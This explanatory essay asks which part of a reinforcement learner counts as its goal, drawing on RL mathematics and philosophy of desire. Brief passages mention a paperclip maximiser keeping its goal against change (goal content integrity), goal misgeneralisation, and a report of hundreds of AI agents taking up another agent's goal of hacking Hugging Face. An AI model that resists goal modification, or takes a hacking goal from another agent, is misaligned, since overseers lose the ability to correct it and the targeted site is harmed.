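# Reward, value and the successor representation: which part of a reinforcement learner is its goal?

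## How a reinforcement learner works, and why its goal is hard to locate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. The agent tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts itself to make larger rewards more likely, without being shown the right action. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals and people learn to choose.

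Reinforcement learning researchers use many words associated with wanting, such as "goal" and "value". Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents the agent's whole task as a case of maximising expected utility, a principle from decision theory that says to weigh how good each outcome would be by how likely it is. But a typical agent's program contains or depends on several different numbers that could represent what the agent wants, so even someone who has the complete program can find it hard to tell which of them, if any, is its goal.

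### The parts of a learner

A maze with five rooms is enough to show all the parts. From Start, an agent can enter the Left passage, which leads to a room with cheese, or the Right passage, which leads to a room with water. The run ends when the agent reaches the cheese or the water.

Each room is a *state*, a situation the agent can be in, and turning left or right is an *action*. The standard theory assumes that a state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so how the agent got there doesn't matter. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule could be "always turn left" or "toss a coin to decide".

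The *reward function* gives a number to each state. Here Cheese has 10, Water has 4 and the other three rooms have 0, and the agent collects the number of the room it is in. Rewards further off count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future, and in this maze it is 0.9. Adding up the shrunken rewards of a run gives the *return*:

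G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

A run to the cheese passes through two empty rooms and reaches the reward of 10 after two steps, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The return for a run to the water is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24.

The *value function*, V, gives the return the agent can expect from a state onward under a particular policy. Start has a value of 8.1 under a policy of always turning left, 3.24 under one of always turning right, and 5.67 under one of tossing a fair coin. An *action value*, Q, is the return the agent can expect from taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy. Turning left at Start has an action value of 8.1, and turning right has one of 3.24.

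Finally, a *world model* is the agent's representation of which states follow which actions, for example that turning left at Start leads to the Left passage, which leads to the cheese. Some agents work without one.

| Room | Leads to | Reward | Value under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left or Right | 0 | 8.1 |
| Left | Cheese | 0 | 9 |
| Right | Water | 0 | 3.6 |
| Cheese | end of run | 10 | 10 |
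| Water | end of run | 4 | 4 |

Conventions vary a little. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, start counting at the next state, which would give Left a value of 10 and Start a value of 9 without changing the agent's choice.

### The Bellman equation

There is a shortcut to the last column of the table. The value of a room is the reward in that room plus the discounted value of whatever room comes next. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and for a maze without chance it reads

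V(s) = R(s) + γ · V(s′)

where s is the present state, s′ the next one and R the reward function. Starting from the end and working backwards, Cheese is worth 10, Left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and Start, for an agent that turns left, is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

Where the next state is a matter of chance, the equation takes an average. Write T(s′|s,a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For an agent that always picks the best action available, the equation becomes

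V(s) = R(s) + γ · maxₐ Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

with the sum running over all the states that might come next. R and T are very different things. T is a fact about the corridors, the same for any creature that walks them, while R is the score that makes one room better than another. The equation multiplies and adds them together, and what comes out is a single number per room.

### Learning the values by walking

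An agent that has never seen the maze cannot work backwards from the end. It can still use the Bellman equation, though, because after every step it is in a position to compare the two sides. If its estimate for the room it has just left does not match the reward there plus the discounted estimate for the room it has just entered, the estimate needs correcting. *Temporal-difference learning* makes the correction a bit at a time:

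V(s) ← V(s) + η · [ r + γ · V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the reward in room s, and η, the step size, sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the error, the gap between the old estimate and the better-informed one.

In this example, the step size is 0.5, all the estimates start at 0, and the agent goes left every time. On the first run, the estimates for Start and the Left passage stay at 0, because the rewards there are 0 and so are the estimates for the rooms that follow. At the cheese, the agent receives 10 and the run ends, so the estimate there moves halfway to 10, from 0 to 5.

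On the second run, the estimate for the Left passage changes for the first time. Its target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate rises halfway there, from 0 to 2.25. The estimate for Cheese rises to 7.5. On the third run, the target for Left is 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, and halfway from 2.25 to 6.75 is 4.5. The estimate for Start also changes for the first time on this run.

| After run | Start | Left | Cheese |
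|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 10 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |

The effect of the cheese creeps back through the maze one room per run, and the estimates settle towards 8.1, 9 and 10. At no point does the agent write down that the Left passage leads to the cheese. It uses that fact every time it walks from one room to the other, and then keeps only the adjusted number. (An agent that went left for ever would also leave its estimate for the Right passage at 0, which is why learners usually try a random action now and then.)

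### What the 9 contains

The Left passage is empty, so the 9 stored for it reflects only that cheese is good and that the passage leads to cheese. The agent has merged these two facts into one number, and the entry doesn't record them separately.

Changing the agent's tastes and the layout of the passages one at a time shows how completely the value merges them. If the agent loses some of its appetite, so that cheese is worth only 4 to it, the correct value for the Left passage falls from 9 to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If the agent likes cheese as much as ever but a builder reroutes the Left passage to the water, which is worth 4, the correct value also falls to 3.6. Someone watching only that entry could not tell which change had happened. The original 9 is just as ambiguous, since it would also be correct for a passage that led half the time to something worth 20 and otherwise to an empty room.

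The entry for Cheese drops to 4 in one case and stays at 10 in the other, so it would distinguish the two changes, but only because the run ends there. If the maze continued past the cheese, that entry too would mix the reward in the room with predictions about later rewards.

The discount factor makes the goal even harder to locate. A discount of 0.9 looks like impatience, which would make it a preference. Murphy also interprets it as a belief, because discounting by γ amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. On that reading, the agent in the Left passage has a value of 9 rather than 10 because it allows for a one-in-ten chance of never reaching the cheese.

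Even the reward function is partly factual. "The Cheese room gives 10" combines the claim that there is cheese in the room with the claim that cheese is worth 10. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, separate these claims. Their world model has three components: transitions (which state follows which action), outcomes (what the agent finds in each state) and utilities (how desirable each outcome is at the moment). Reinforcement learning normally combines outcomes and utilities into one function from states to rewards, they note, but they keep the two separate because hunger changes how desirable a food pellet is without changing where it lies. Niv, Joel and Dayan, in *A normative perspective on motivation*, treat motivation as a mapping from outcomes to utilities. A hungry rat and a thirsty rat could then agree on every fact about the maze, including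 what is in each room, and still turn opposite ways at Start.

### Agents that store values, agents that plan, agents that learn a policy

Not every agent contains all of these quantities, and which ones it contains depends on how it makes its choices.

Some agents store values and look them up. State values alone don't help them much, because an agent that knows Left is worth 9 and Right is worth 3.6 can't choose a turn unless it also knows which passage each turn leads to. Such agents therefore usually store action values, here 8.1 for turning left at Start and 3.24 for turning right, and choose the action with the larger value. The best-known method, Q-learning, learns action values with the temporal-difference update above, replacing V(s′) with the best action value in the next state. A *cached value* is a number that an agent stores and uses without recomputing the predictions behind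 it. Looking it up takes almost no computation. Such an agent also doesn't need an internal reward function, because it only needs to receive the rewards.

A planning agent has a world model and a reward function, and calculates values when it needs them. At Start, it traces the left turn through the passage to the cheese and the right turn to the water, discounts both rewards, and compares 8.1 with 3.24. It doesn't need to store the intermediate value of 9. Planning can require a lot of computation. Two choices in each of twenty successive rooms give more than a million paths, and Daw and colleagues call a full comparison of long sequences practically impossible. In practice, planners search only some of the paths, or stop partway and use a cached value for the rest. One program can therefore contain both a reward function and values that only approximate what the rewards imply.

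Some agents learn a policy directly. Let p be the probability of turning left at Start. The expected return is 8.1p + 3.24(1 − p), which grows as p grows, so a learner that keeps adjusting p in the direction of higher return will end up turning left nearly always. It doesn't need the formula, because it can estimate that direction from the returns of its own runs. Murphy calls these policy gradient methods. The trained agent may contain only a single probability close to 1, and neither the 10 nor the 9. Many of these learners also keep a value function during training, because it makes the estimates less noisy. Daw and colleagues point out that in such a design the values are essential for learning a good policy, but only the policy determines the decisions.

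All of these agents turn left in the maze on an ordinary day, but they behave differently when something changes. Suppose someone carries each agent straight to the Cheese room, where it finds that the cheese has spoiled and is now worth 1. The planner changes one number in its reward function, calculates that turning left is now worth 0.81, and turns right on its next run. The agent with cached values corrects its estimate for the Cheese room, but its entry for turning left at Start is still 8.1. With a step size of 0.5, it will walk to the spoiled cheese six more times before that entry drops below 3.24, the value for turning right. The agent with only a policy also keeps turning left until further training changes the policy. Rerouting the corridors causes the same problem. Daw and colleagues observe that cached values and policies do not reflect a change in either the transitions or the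 utilities until the agent has had a chance to relearn them.

When the second agent heads for the bad cheese, its latest experience of the cheese counts against going, but its stored action value counts in favour. Two observers looking at the same program can therefore disagree about what the agent wants. One who identifies the goal with the reward will say that the agent is mistaken about how to get what it wants. One who identifies the goal with the stored value will say that the agent is doing exactly what it wants, but that its wants are out of date.

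Carvalho and colleagues compare planning with caching in a three-armed maze. They add an intermediate design, the successor representation, which stores predictions about future states separately from the rewards. The location of the reward can also vary. In Murphy's opening diagram, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal, whereas in the standard formalism a few pages later, the environment sends them.

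Locating the goal is no simpler in brains. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews evidence that rodents and people use both planning and cached values, in partly distinct circuits. June Ku has proposed inferring a person's values from the brain's decision process. Anyone who tries this will therefore find more than one quantity that looks like a value, and will need a reason for picking one of them.

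## What a component must do to count as the agent's utility

Decision theory gives what an agent wants and what it believes separate jobs, so it is a natural place to look for a reason to pick one quantity over another. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes about the simplest decision system that keeps the two apart. His example is a person whose sister has pneumonia, and the system has four parts:

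- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, or she dies
- a list of actions: give her penicillin, or don't
- a utility function, which gives each outcome a number: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome after each action: she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it

To choose, the system multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability under an action and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility:

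EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) · U(o)

Penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and doing without it scores 0.3, so the system gives the penicillin.

Outcomes have utility, and actions have expected utility. Both are numbers, but Yudkowsky treats swapping one for the other as what programmers call a type error. He imagines a philosopher who argues that everyone is selfish because people care only about their own states of mind. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice above the others. This replaces a claim about utility, that the mother ranks futures only by how she will feel in them, with a claim about expected utility, that she picked the action with the highest expected utility. The second claim is true of anyone who chooses actions this way, whatever they care about, including this mother, whose utility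 function gives a high number to a future in which she is dead and her son is alive.

English uses the same verb in "I want to give my sister penicillin" and "I want to save my sister", which hides the difference between them. Only saving her appears in the utility function. It is a *terminal value*, something wanted for its own sake (philosophers also say "final" or "intrinsic"), whereas penicillin has only *instrumental value*, as a means. If the person becomes convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 swap. The person will then fight to keep penicillin away from her, although the utilities of 1 and 0 stay the same. This is why Yudkowsky locates instrumental values in the conditional probability function.

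His first definition of terminal values, as things that are desirable whatever their consequences, is too strict. He wouldn't save his sister if doing so made a black hole swallow the Earth, but he still values her life for its own sake. The formal version avoids this problem by treating "she recovers, and then the black hole comes" as a single outcome with its own utility. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) gives the general rule that a description's desirability is independent of belief only if the description is specific enough to fit a single possible world. "Chocolate tonight" covers many possible situations, some with fresh chocolate and some with stale, so its desirability is an average over them, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

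### The value of a state

In the maze, the outcome is the whole run, and its utility is the return. The reward in the Cheese room is one term in that sum. The action value of turning left is an expected utility. The 9 for the Left passage is harder to classify because it is assigned to a state of the world, as a utility is, but depends on what the agent expects to happen later.

Tarsney's framework in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows why a state's value is easy to mistake for a utility. He pictures a decision problem as a branching tree with utilities only at the tips. Each smaller tree that starts at a fork also gets a number, the highest expected utility available from there on, and a state's value is a number of this kind. An agent at a fork can choose by these numbers alone. They give it a fixed ranking of the smaller trees, and it takes the best one on offer,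 just as if it wanted that tree for its own sake. The difference appears when the builder reroutes the Left passage, because the room then begins a different tree and its value falls, while the utilities at the tips stay the same.

Something can also be both an end and a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep worrying. The two terms of the Bellman equation divide a room's value in the same way, into its worth in itself and its worth as a way of getting to the next room.

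### The belief test

If utilities and probabilities are separate inputs, we can test which of them a component belongs to by checking whether it changes when the agent learns only a new fact about what leads to what. Such a fact changes the conditional probability function but not the utility function, so a component that changes with it is at least partly a prediction.

Yudkowsky opens with an example. Someone wants chocolate, knows that a supermarket a mile away sells it, and pockets the car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, so the shopper puts the keys back and phones for a chocolate pizza. Wanting the keys and wanting to drive both fail the belief test because the news ended them. Wanting chocolate passes because it continued after the news. The philosopher Michael Smith, whose view Cox (2020) discusses, holds that a desire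 for a means consists partly of the desire for the end and the belief connecting the two. This would explain why the desire for the keys disappears as soon as the belief does.

A component can pass this test and still vary with appetite, because the test concerns only changes that come from new facts. After a large meal the shopper may not want chocolate at all, though no belief about shops or roads has changed. One can describe this as a change in the utilities themselves, as Niv, Joel and Dayan do, or keep the utilities fixed and count "chocolate while hungry" and "chocolate while full" as different outcomes.

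Some philosophers doubt that desire and belief are separate. In *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), Lewis imagines a department choosing between Neiss, an affable old friend of yours, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe it would be good to hire him. Lewis distinguishes warm desires from cold ones, and he thinks your cold desire to hire the best candidate moved you, so your belief did not move you against all your desires.

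He also argued against the opposing view mathematically. On that view, a rational agent's desire for something, A, always equals its degree of belief that A is good:

V(A) = P(A is good)

Lewis added the assumption that learning that A is true leaves the desire for A unchanged. If the desire for A also equals the probability that A is good, then "A" and "A is good" must be statistically independent, and ordinary learning can destroy independence. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) gives the example of an agent that learns that at least one of the two is true. Suppose they began as independent with a probability of 50% each, so that the four combinations of true and false had 25% each. The news rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves three equally likely ones. "A is good" holds in two of them, so the desire for A is now 2/3. If the agent then learns that A is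 true, two combinations remain and "A is good" holds in one, so the desire drops to 1/2, contrary to Lewis's assumption.

The weak point is probably the added assumption. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* shows that this assumption contradicts the decision theory Lewis was using, in which desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and old news is neither welcome nor unwelcome. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that the proof rests on a false assumption. Others keep the proof and change the view it attacks. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, let the meaning of "A is good" depend on the agent's own state of mind, so the proof no longer applies. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, equates desire with expected goodness, which allows goodness to come in degrees, and finds no conflict with decision theory.

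So Lewis did not establish that desires can't be beliefs about what is good, but the belief test doesn't depend on that claim. Bradley and List defend the view he attacked by splitting each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and treating beliefs about the two as independent. A purely factual discovery then leaves beliefs about what is good unchanged, which is all the test requires. This won't work for everyone. Bradley and List mention people who are good at the high jump and poor at sprinting, and who would therefore prefer high-jumping to count for more in what makes a good athlete. News about their own abilities would change that preference, so the test gives no clear result for agents like these.

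The wider dispute is still open. In *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, McCormack (2023) argues that Alex Gregory, who defends a version of desire-as-belief, overestimates how far desires respond to evidence. Hazlett, in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, argues that a person can rationally want a thing while thinking it isn't good, whereas nobody can rationally believe a claim while thinking it untrue.

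### The control test

The utility function is an input to every choice, so a component counts as the agent's utility only if changing it, with beliefs held fixed, would change what the agent chooses, whatever the component is called. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Similarly, if the shopper's taste for chocolate became a taste for crisps, with no change of belief, the shopper would ignore the news about the chocolate and drive to the supermarket anyway, whereas changing the words "chocolate lover" on the shopper's mug would not affect the choice.

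Too many things pass this test. Replacing the calculated 0.9 for penicillin with 0.2 would change the choice just as changing the utilities would, but that number fails the belief test, so the two tests together exclude it. Reflexes are harder to exclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard objection to theories that equate desire with a disposition to act: a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. The usual fix is to say that an agent desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring that thing about. The shopper who can't get chocolate by driving tries the telephone, whereas nobody who has stopped stuttering looks for another way to stutter. Even this definition has exceptions. Dennis Stampe points out that a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may serve that way out of nerves.

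### The revision test

One test of whether a component is the agent's utility is whether the agent would keep it, or alter it for the sake of something else, if it could rewrite its own components. An agent has to judge any rewrite by what it wants now. It has reason to replace a poor plan, but if it replaces a final goal, it can expect to end up with less of what it currently wants. Tarsney gives the stock example of a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it came to want as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists "goal content integrity" among the instrumental goals that researchers have identified for advanced AI.

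The shopper would happily switch to a nearer supermarket if one opened. Offering a pill that replaces the taste for chocolate with an equal taste for carrots would reveal more. If the shopper takes it because carrots are cheaper and the pleasure is the same, they wanted chocolate only for the pleasure. If they refuse because it would mean a future without chocolate, they wanted the chocolate itself. The reason for taking the pill matters more than the choice to take it, because an agent may give up something it wants for its own sake when keeping it has bad enough consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a person wants to yell at a drunk in the street but also wants not to act on that desire, for fear of rocks through the window.

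Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863) raises a different difficulty, which is that means can become ends. Money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it buys. By association many come to want it for itself, and the desire to possess it can keep growing while the desires it once served fade. A miser offered a cure for the love of money would presumably refuse, so the revision test would count money as one of the miser's ends even though it began as a means. That seems right, since the test concerns what the agent wants now, however that want arose. Yudkowsky's ideal planner would never change in this way, because it can fetch its keys without coming to want them for themselves. He accepts that human brains don't separate ends and means so neatly.

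Mill also separates desire from habit. People keep doing some things out of habit after they stop desiring them, sometimes against their deliberate preference. Someone who saves money only out of habit in this way would gladly lose the habit, unlike a miser, though both might save the same amount.

### The ownership test

The agent itself must represent the component, which can't exist only in the environment or in the designer's mind. The supermarket's owner wants people to spend money, and the drive would have served that aim, but the aim is in the owner's head and plays no part in the shopper's decision. The taste for chocolate qualifies because it is in the shopper. Without this requirement, anything that an agent's behaviour happens to benefit could count as its goal.

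But a goal may be real without being represented anywhere. Interpretationist philosophers such as Donald Davidson treat a desire as a state of the whole organism, which exists if it makes sense of the organism's behaviour. *Math for AI safety* describes a related idea, Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", as increasingly useful for describing and predicting AI agents. The interpretationists may be right about goals in general, but the ownership test is only meant to identify which part of an agent is its goal, and some agents may have no such part.

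### What the designer wanted, what training rewarded, what the agent pursues

The four tests concern only what a trained agent now pursues. People often confuse this with what its designer wanted or what reward its training used.

The designer's wishes and the training reward can differ because someone has mistaken a means for an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she loves them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health. When people choose between stretches of experience, they consider where each one leads as well as the rewards within it. A common method of learning a reward function from their choices assumes that they compare only the rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove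 that, given enough data on choices between two single steps from the same state, this method recovers the value function and treats it as the reward.

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much harm mixing value into reward can do. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an unpleasant intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward, which sends it back to the common state. Say the goal gives a reward of 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. Repeating the cycle then yields 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose that the learned reward for the intermediate state is 5, because people value it as the way to the goal. Under the learned reward, the agent averages 5 per step by staying there and only about 1.03 by repeating the cycle. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step for ever, the worst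 result possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment even a slight mixture of value into reward has this effect, provided the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. The theorem covers only this example, though they expect the problem in any environment where rewarding states are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in.

An agent can also keep the abilities it showed in training but pursue something other than the training reward, which *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* calls *goal misgeneralisation*. In the maze, an agent that had learned to seek cheese and one that had learned to turn left would behave identically until someone moved the cheese.

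An agent can even get a goal from another agent, rather than from its designer or its training. *Math for AI safety* reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent supplied it. That goal could still pass the ownership test, which depends on where a goal is represented, not on who supplied it.

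## The reward function as the goal

Of all the numbers in and around a reinforcement learner, the reward function looks most like a utility function. The case for calling it the agent's goal has three premises:

1. The reward function defines success. An agent has done well exactly to the extent that its return is high.
2. The values follow from it. Anyone who knows the reward function, the discount factor, the policy and the layout of the maze can work out the value of every room.
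3. The reward function stays the same when the agent learns only a new fact about what leads to what. Rerouting the Left passage changes the passage's value, but cheese is still worth 10.

Haas (2022), in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*, likewise describes reward as the "intrinsic desirability" of a state, as opposed to its expected value. The premises are close to true by definition, so the argument depends on an unstated assumption that whatever defines success for a learner is also what the learner wants. This doesn't always hold, since a school can define success by exam marks even if its pupils don't care about them.

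### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the bolder claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Under this reward hypothesis, the number need not represent pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and Haas distinguished reward from pleasure and pain, using the example of an athlete who endures painful training for a later achievement.

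Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

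- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if it ranks apple over banana over chocolate, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good to it as the banana.

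Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function ranks the lotteries by their expected utility. Here, each whole history has a utility. These utilities are easy to convert into rewards. The reward at each step is the amount by which that step raised the utility of the agent's history so far. But such a reward can depend on everything that has happened to the agent, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step.

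To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must shrink the gap between them by a factor that depends only on t:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Here t·A means step t followed by history A, and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. In the maze, cheese is worth 10 and water 4, a gap of 6. Putting an empty passage before each reduces their values to 9 and 3.6, and the gap to 5.4, which is 0.9 × 6.

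The rest of the proof is short. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. Then t·B is just the step t, and the equation becomes

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

This has the form of the Bellman equation, with u(t) as the reward for the step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount factor represent them this way. The discount factor may differ from step to step, and the reward is unique except for its scale.

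Some ordinary-looking goals break the axioms. For example, a diner who wants two different courses prefers fish after soup but soup after fish. Whichever dish the diner prefers on its own, one of the two first courses reverses that preference. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink the difference in value between the dishes but can't reverse it, so the fifth axiom fails. The independence axiom can fail when a taxi should be as fast as possible, provided its expected energy use stays under a limit. This goal ranks a slow plan within the limit above a fast plan over it. But if each plan is mixed half and half with a third that uses very little energy, the expected energy use of both mixtures may be under the limit, and then the mixture containing the fast plan ranks higher.

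The theorem derives a reward function from preferences, so it doesn't show that an existing agent has the preferences its training reward would represent. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish subjective goals, where the agent holds the preferences and can compute the reward from its own observations, from objective goals, where a designer holds the preferences and sends the agent a signal. The mathematics is almost the same for both, but with objective goals the reward function represents what the designer wants.

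### Tasks that no reward can express

A reward function may not be able to express what its designer wants. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who has a task in mind and writes a reward function to get a learning agent to do it. The paper proves that for some tasks, no Markov reward makes the policies the designer accepts, and only those, optimal.

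A small example with two states and two actions can be described as two rooms that Bob visits in turn, each with a red button and a blue one. Alice wants him to press different colours in the two rooms, and doesn't mind which comes first. To make "red, then blue" and "blue, then red" both optimal, the reward must make red and blue equally good in each room. But then "red, then red" is optimal too. The same problem arises if Alice wants a robot on a grid always to move in one direction, whichever direction it picks.

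Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth axiom, since what Alice wants in one room depends on what Bob did in the other. They report that Abel and others later remedied it by enlarging the state. If the state records which button Bob pressed last, a Markov reward can penalise a repeat. The result therefore limits what rewards can express with a given description of the world, but doesn't show that some goals are beyond rewards altogether. Such failures aren't rare, though. In small environments, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

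Another of their theorems bears on the third premise. A task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. Alice may then need to know which environment Bob will inhabit before she can write his reward. Learning what leads to what in that environment can change which reward function she should choose, even though her task stays the same. Abel and colleagues suggest treating reward as a language in which Alice conveys the task, rather than as the task itself. Designers also use rewards to help an agent learn faster, which is a further reason not to assume that every reward is something anyone wants for its own sake.

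### Desire as reward

Some philosophers think that reward explains human desire. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that to desire something intrinsically is to "constitute" it as a reward, where a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) illustrates the theory's appeal with a case from Warren Quinn. Radioman turns on every radio he finds, but he gets no pleasure from it and can't give a reason for it. He seems to have a disposition to turn on radios but no desire to do so. The reward theory implies this too, at least if a playing radio triggers no learning in him.

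Schroeder identifies a desire with the wiring that makes a representation of the desired thing contribute to a reward signal, rather than with a burst of brain activity, because people keep their desires while they sleep. His view is close to saying that the brain contains a reward function whose entries are the person's intrinsic desires. Haas makes the weaker assumption that minds like ours assign rewards to sensory observations below the level of awareness, and leaves open how they do it.

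Pober objects that desire depends on the reward we expect, not the reward we receive. In one of his examples, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. In another, Homer buys a Milky Way because he adored them as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. The reward theory implies that Marge desired frog legs all along and that Homer did not desire the Milky Way. Its defenders can answer that Marge already wanted that sort of taste but didn't know frog legs had it, and that Homer wanted a taste he wrongly believed the bar would have. Pober accepts that they can give this answer but finds it strained.

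His main argument is that a desire has to move us before we get what we want, while the brain registers reward only after we receive it. He cites an experiment in which monkeys could press a lever for apple juice when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, the neurons fired when the light blinked and no longer when the juice arrived.

The timing argument works against identifying a desire with the receipt of a reward. It is weaker against identifying a desire with a stored reward function, because a planner can consult that function before it acts. Pober proposes instead that to desire something is to have a reward system that predicts it will be rewarding, which ties desire more closely to value than to reward. This difference affects how we judge addicts, whose reward systems consistently predict more reward from the drug than it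 brings. Arpaly and Schroeder treat the inflated prediction as separate from desire, and so think that addiction can lessen responsibility, whereas Pober's account treats the prediction as the desire itself.

According to a review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, we ordinarily speak of rewards only where someone deserves something or has knowingly worked for it. A theory of what triggers learning may therefore not be a theory of rewards in that sense, but Schroeder's argument from reward to desire assumes that it is.

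Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that rewards capture only some of what a person values. The paper's example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. She no longer cares about separating meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" and not "spicy or mild?", and the question affects what she eats. A reward function assigns numbers to states, so the world has to be divided into states first. Aronowitz argues that for creatures with limited time to think, this division is itself part of what they value.

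### Where an animal's rewards come from

A programmer can write the reward function of a game-playing agent, and the program then sends the agent points. An animal gets no points from its environment, only sensory observations such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and it has to work out for itself how good they are. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox" in *Where does value come from?* (2019).

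One answer is that evolution built the reward function in. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for hunger and fatigue, but point out that a hamburger is also worth less to a vegetarian, or to someone nervous about an exam. They propose instead that the brain stores *setpoints*, states it is trying to reach, and that reward is the reduction in the distance to them. Suppose an animal's setpoints for food and water are both 10, and it now has 8 units of food and 2 of water. Its distance from the setpoints is √(2² + 8²), or about 8.25. Drinking two units reduces the distance to about 6.32, a reward of about 1.9, whereas eating two units reduces it only to 8, a reward of about 0.25. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people acquire further setpoints for things like money, health and moral worth.

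An animal may compute its reward from something more basic, such as how far its hydration is from a setpoint. The reward for water shrinks as the animal drinks, but the setpoint stays the same. The setpoint would then be a better candidate for the goal than the reward, which measures progress towards it.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, also put the source of reward inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system, but outside the part that learns and decides. The rest of the body is part of the environment for this learner. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* divides an agent similarly. The reward function is in the world, the desires apply to the agent's model of the world, and a separate process keeps adjusting the desires to match the reward. The whole system then maximises reward, while the part that plans acts on its desires. Whether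 the reward function is "in the agent" depends on where we draw the agent's boundary.

### Reward as a means to something else

Singh and colleagues also ask which reward function would be best for an animal. They start from a fitness function, which scores a whole life, and a range of environments the animal might be born into. The optimal reward function is the one that gives a learner the highest average fitness across those environments, whether or not it resembles the fitness function.

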